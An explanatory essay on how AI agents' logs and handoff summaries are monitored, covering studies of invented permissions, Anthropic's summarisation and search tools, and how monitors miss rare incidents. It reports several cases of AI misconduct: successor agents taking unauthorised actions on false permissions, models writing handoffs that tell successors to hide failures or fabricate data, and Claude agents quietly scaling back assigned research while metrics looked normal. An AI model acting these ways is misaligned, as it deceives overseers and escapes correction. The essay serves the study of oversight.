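Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether summaries contain permissions or restrictions that nobody gave. The tasks were artificial, such as correcting customer records or publishing a report, and each came with a list of what the agent was allowed to do. The successor agent received only the summary and a general system prompt, not the user's original request. Simple software flagged some of the summaries, and two AI readers then checked those. Chu counted an error only if both readers agreed.

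| Model | Summaries | Unsupported restriction | Unsupported permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates are probably higher, because nobody read the summaries that the software passed, and two people who rechecked some of the flagged ones found more errors than the AI readers did. Even if only 2.4% of summaries contain an invented restriction, an agent that writes eight summaries during a task has an 18% chance of inventing at least one restriction, assuming the errors are independent. Both models are small, however, and stronger ones may do better.

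In one case, a man named Ben Mehta approved a change of name and then withdrew his approval, but the summary said that he had approved it with a condition. Chu restored the task to the moment of the handoff and ran the successor four times. It made the change in two of those runs, but never when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Over two sets of such reruns, removing false permissions cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. In a later, smaller set, the number fell only from 17 to 11 out of 48.

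Removing invented restrictions had a less certain effect. In Chu's main, preplanned test, successors asked for unnecessary confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 without the invented restriction. That difference could easily be due to chance. A follow-up test found an effect, but Chu calls it fragile. Unnecessary requests for confirmation mostly waste time, while a false permission can lead to deleted records.

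Part of the problem came from the agent's instructions, which included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one that explained where requirements come from, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Adding the correct permissions to the summary also helped, but only partly overrode a false approval Chu had planted. A developer can avoid depending on the summary by having software block any action that isn't on the list of permissions.

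Chu cites an OpenAI report that models in training wrote some handoff summaries telling the successor to hide failures or to make up missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI says better grading made such summaries less common in later training. Someone who reads only the agent's final report would see neither the failure nor the instruction to hide it, so a sampling audit of an agent's work should include its handoff summaries.

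### How AI developers read their own logs

AI companies hold far more logs than their staff could read, so they use models to summarise and search them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system that Anthropic built when it first let Claude operate computers in 2024. The system summarises hundreds of exchanges, usually from a single user, in one report. A single request to click a button looks harmless, but thousands of them may come from a business that fakes clicks on advertisements, and the report can reveal that pattern.

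Staff compared a sample of the summaries of single exchanges with the originals. Including summaries with minor faults, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. Reports on a user's overall activity were harder to check. If a report suggested misuse, a reviewer opened the exchanges it cited and also a random sample, in case the cited ones were unrepresentative. But if a report wrongly made a user look harmless, nobody opened the exchanges.

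Clio, another of Anthropic's systems, summarises what people in general use Claude for. It notes the topic of each conversation, groups similar conversations, and has a model write a title and description for each group (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*). Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test it, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats from known categories. Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

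Artificial chats may be easier to sort than real ones, which can shift between topics. The test also doesn't measure whether each group's description is faithful. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that come from only a few accounts, so it leaves out rare uses. It is useful for learning what is common, and it has exposed a network of spam accounts, but it can't show that something never happens.

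A more recent tool, Anthropic Insights, has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation in a sample. Anthropic began letting outside research groups write such questions in 2026. Fixed questions make the results easier to audit, because people can answer the same questions about a random subset of the conversations.

### Searching millions of logs for something rare

Safety teams often need to know whether a dangerous event happened even once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a search, based on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, the filters that stop Claude from helping build biological weapons didn't run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have alerted reviewers.

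Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything people had typed in those conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Staff read only flagged transcripts, so they couldn't learn what the scan had missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones wouldn't help much. If 100 of the 133 million exchanges were dangerous and the scan missed half of them, someone who read 10,000 random unflagged exchanges would have about a 0.4% chance of finding a dangerous one. Planting dangerous conversations among the real ones is a more useful test. If the scan catches 100 out of 100 planted conversations, it probably misses fewer than 3% of that kind, though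 it may do worse on kinds that nobody thought to plant.

Anthropic's even larger search for the cybersecurity incidents first covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The search used an AI agent to locate transcripts and missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff discovered these while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them. Checking a sample of the original 141,000 could not have exposed this mistake, because the missing transcripts weren't among them.

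The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and staff already knew what these four looked like.

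A second stage of monitoring makes large searches practical, but it can discard correct alarms from the first. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), discusses Anthropic's tests of its two-stage monitoring of agents. The second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it removed most of the correct alarms.

Sometimes an agent states plainly in its log what it is doing, but nobody reads it. A blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while they looked for training data that seemed harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent had concerns about the task and wrote in the notebook that it would stop looking for new methods and only refine old ones, and others did the same. The researchers mostly watched scores, datasets and summaries, which all looked normal.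 After three days, someone noticed that progress was slow and opened the notebook.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that automatic monitoring would cover most of the company's internal use of agents. People outside a company can check its account of a log only if they can see the log. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in September that Anthropic hadn't released the logs he requested. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access.

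### Reports that link to the log

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for reviewing a single very long run. Their example is an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 that tried to produce a machine-learning paper. It used 79 sub-agents, filled its context window eight times and generated almost 13 million tokens. Reading all of them at ordinary speed would take a person about four months of full-time work. Reading only the main agent's share would take about 75 hours but would miss the 89% that the sub-agents produced.

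Transect places the run on a timeline. Ordinary software adds the facts the log records directly, such as messages from the human operator and the points where the context window filled up. Judge models then divide the run into phases and label what the agent was doing, using categories the evaluator defined in advance. A reviewer who doubts a label can click through to the part of the log it came from.

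The first kind of entry is much more dependable than the second. Transect can collect labels from several judge models and show how far they agree, but Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't make a label correct. The built-in labels for sub-agents can also be wrong, because they come from the instructions each sub-agent received. A sub-agent told to check the results is labeled a checker even if it never opened them.

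In the example, the timeline showed that the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and on writing the paper, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. Links to individual passages can't confirm that a stage is missing, so reviewers can instead read random passages with other labels and check whether the judge models mislabelled any work on hypotheses. If 60 such passages contain none, such work probably makes up less than 5% of the material with those labels.
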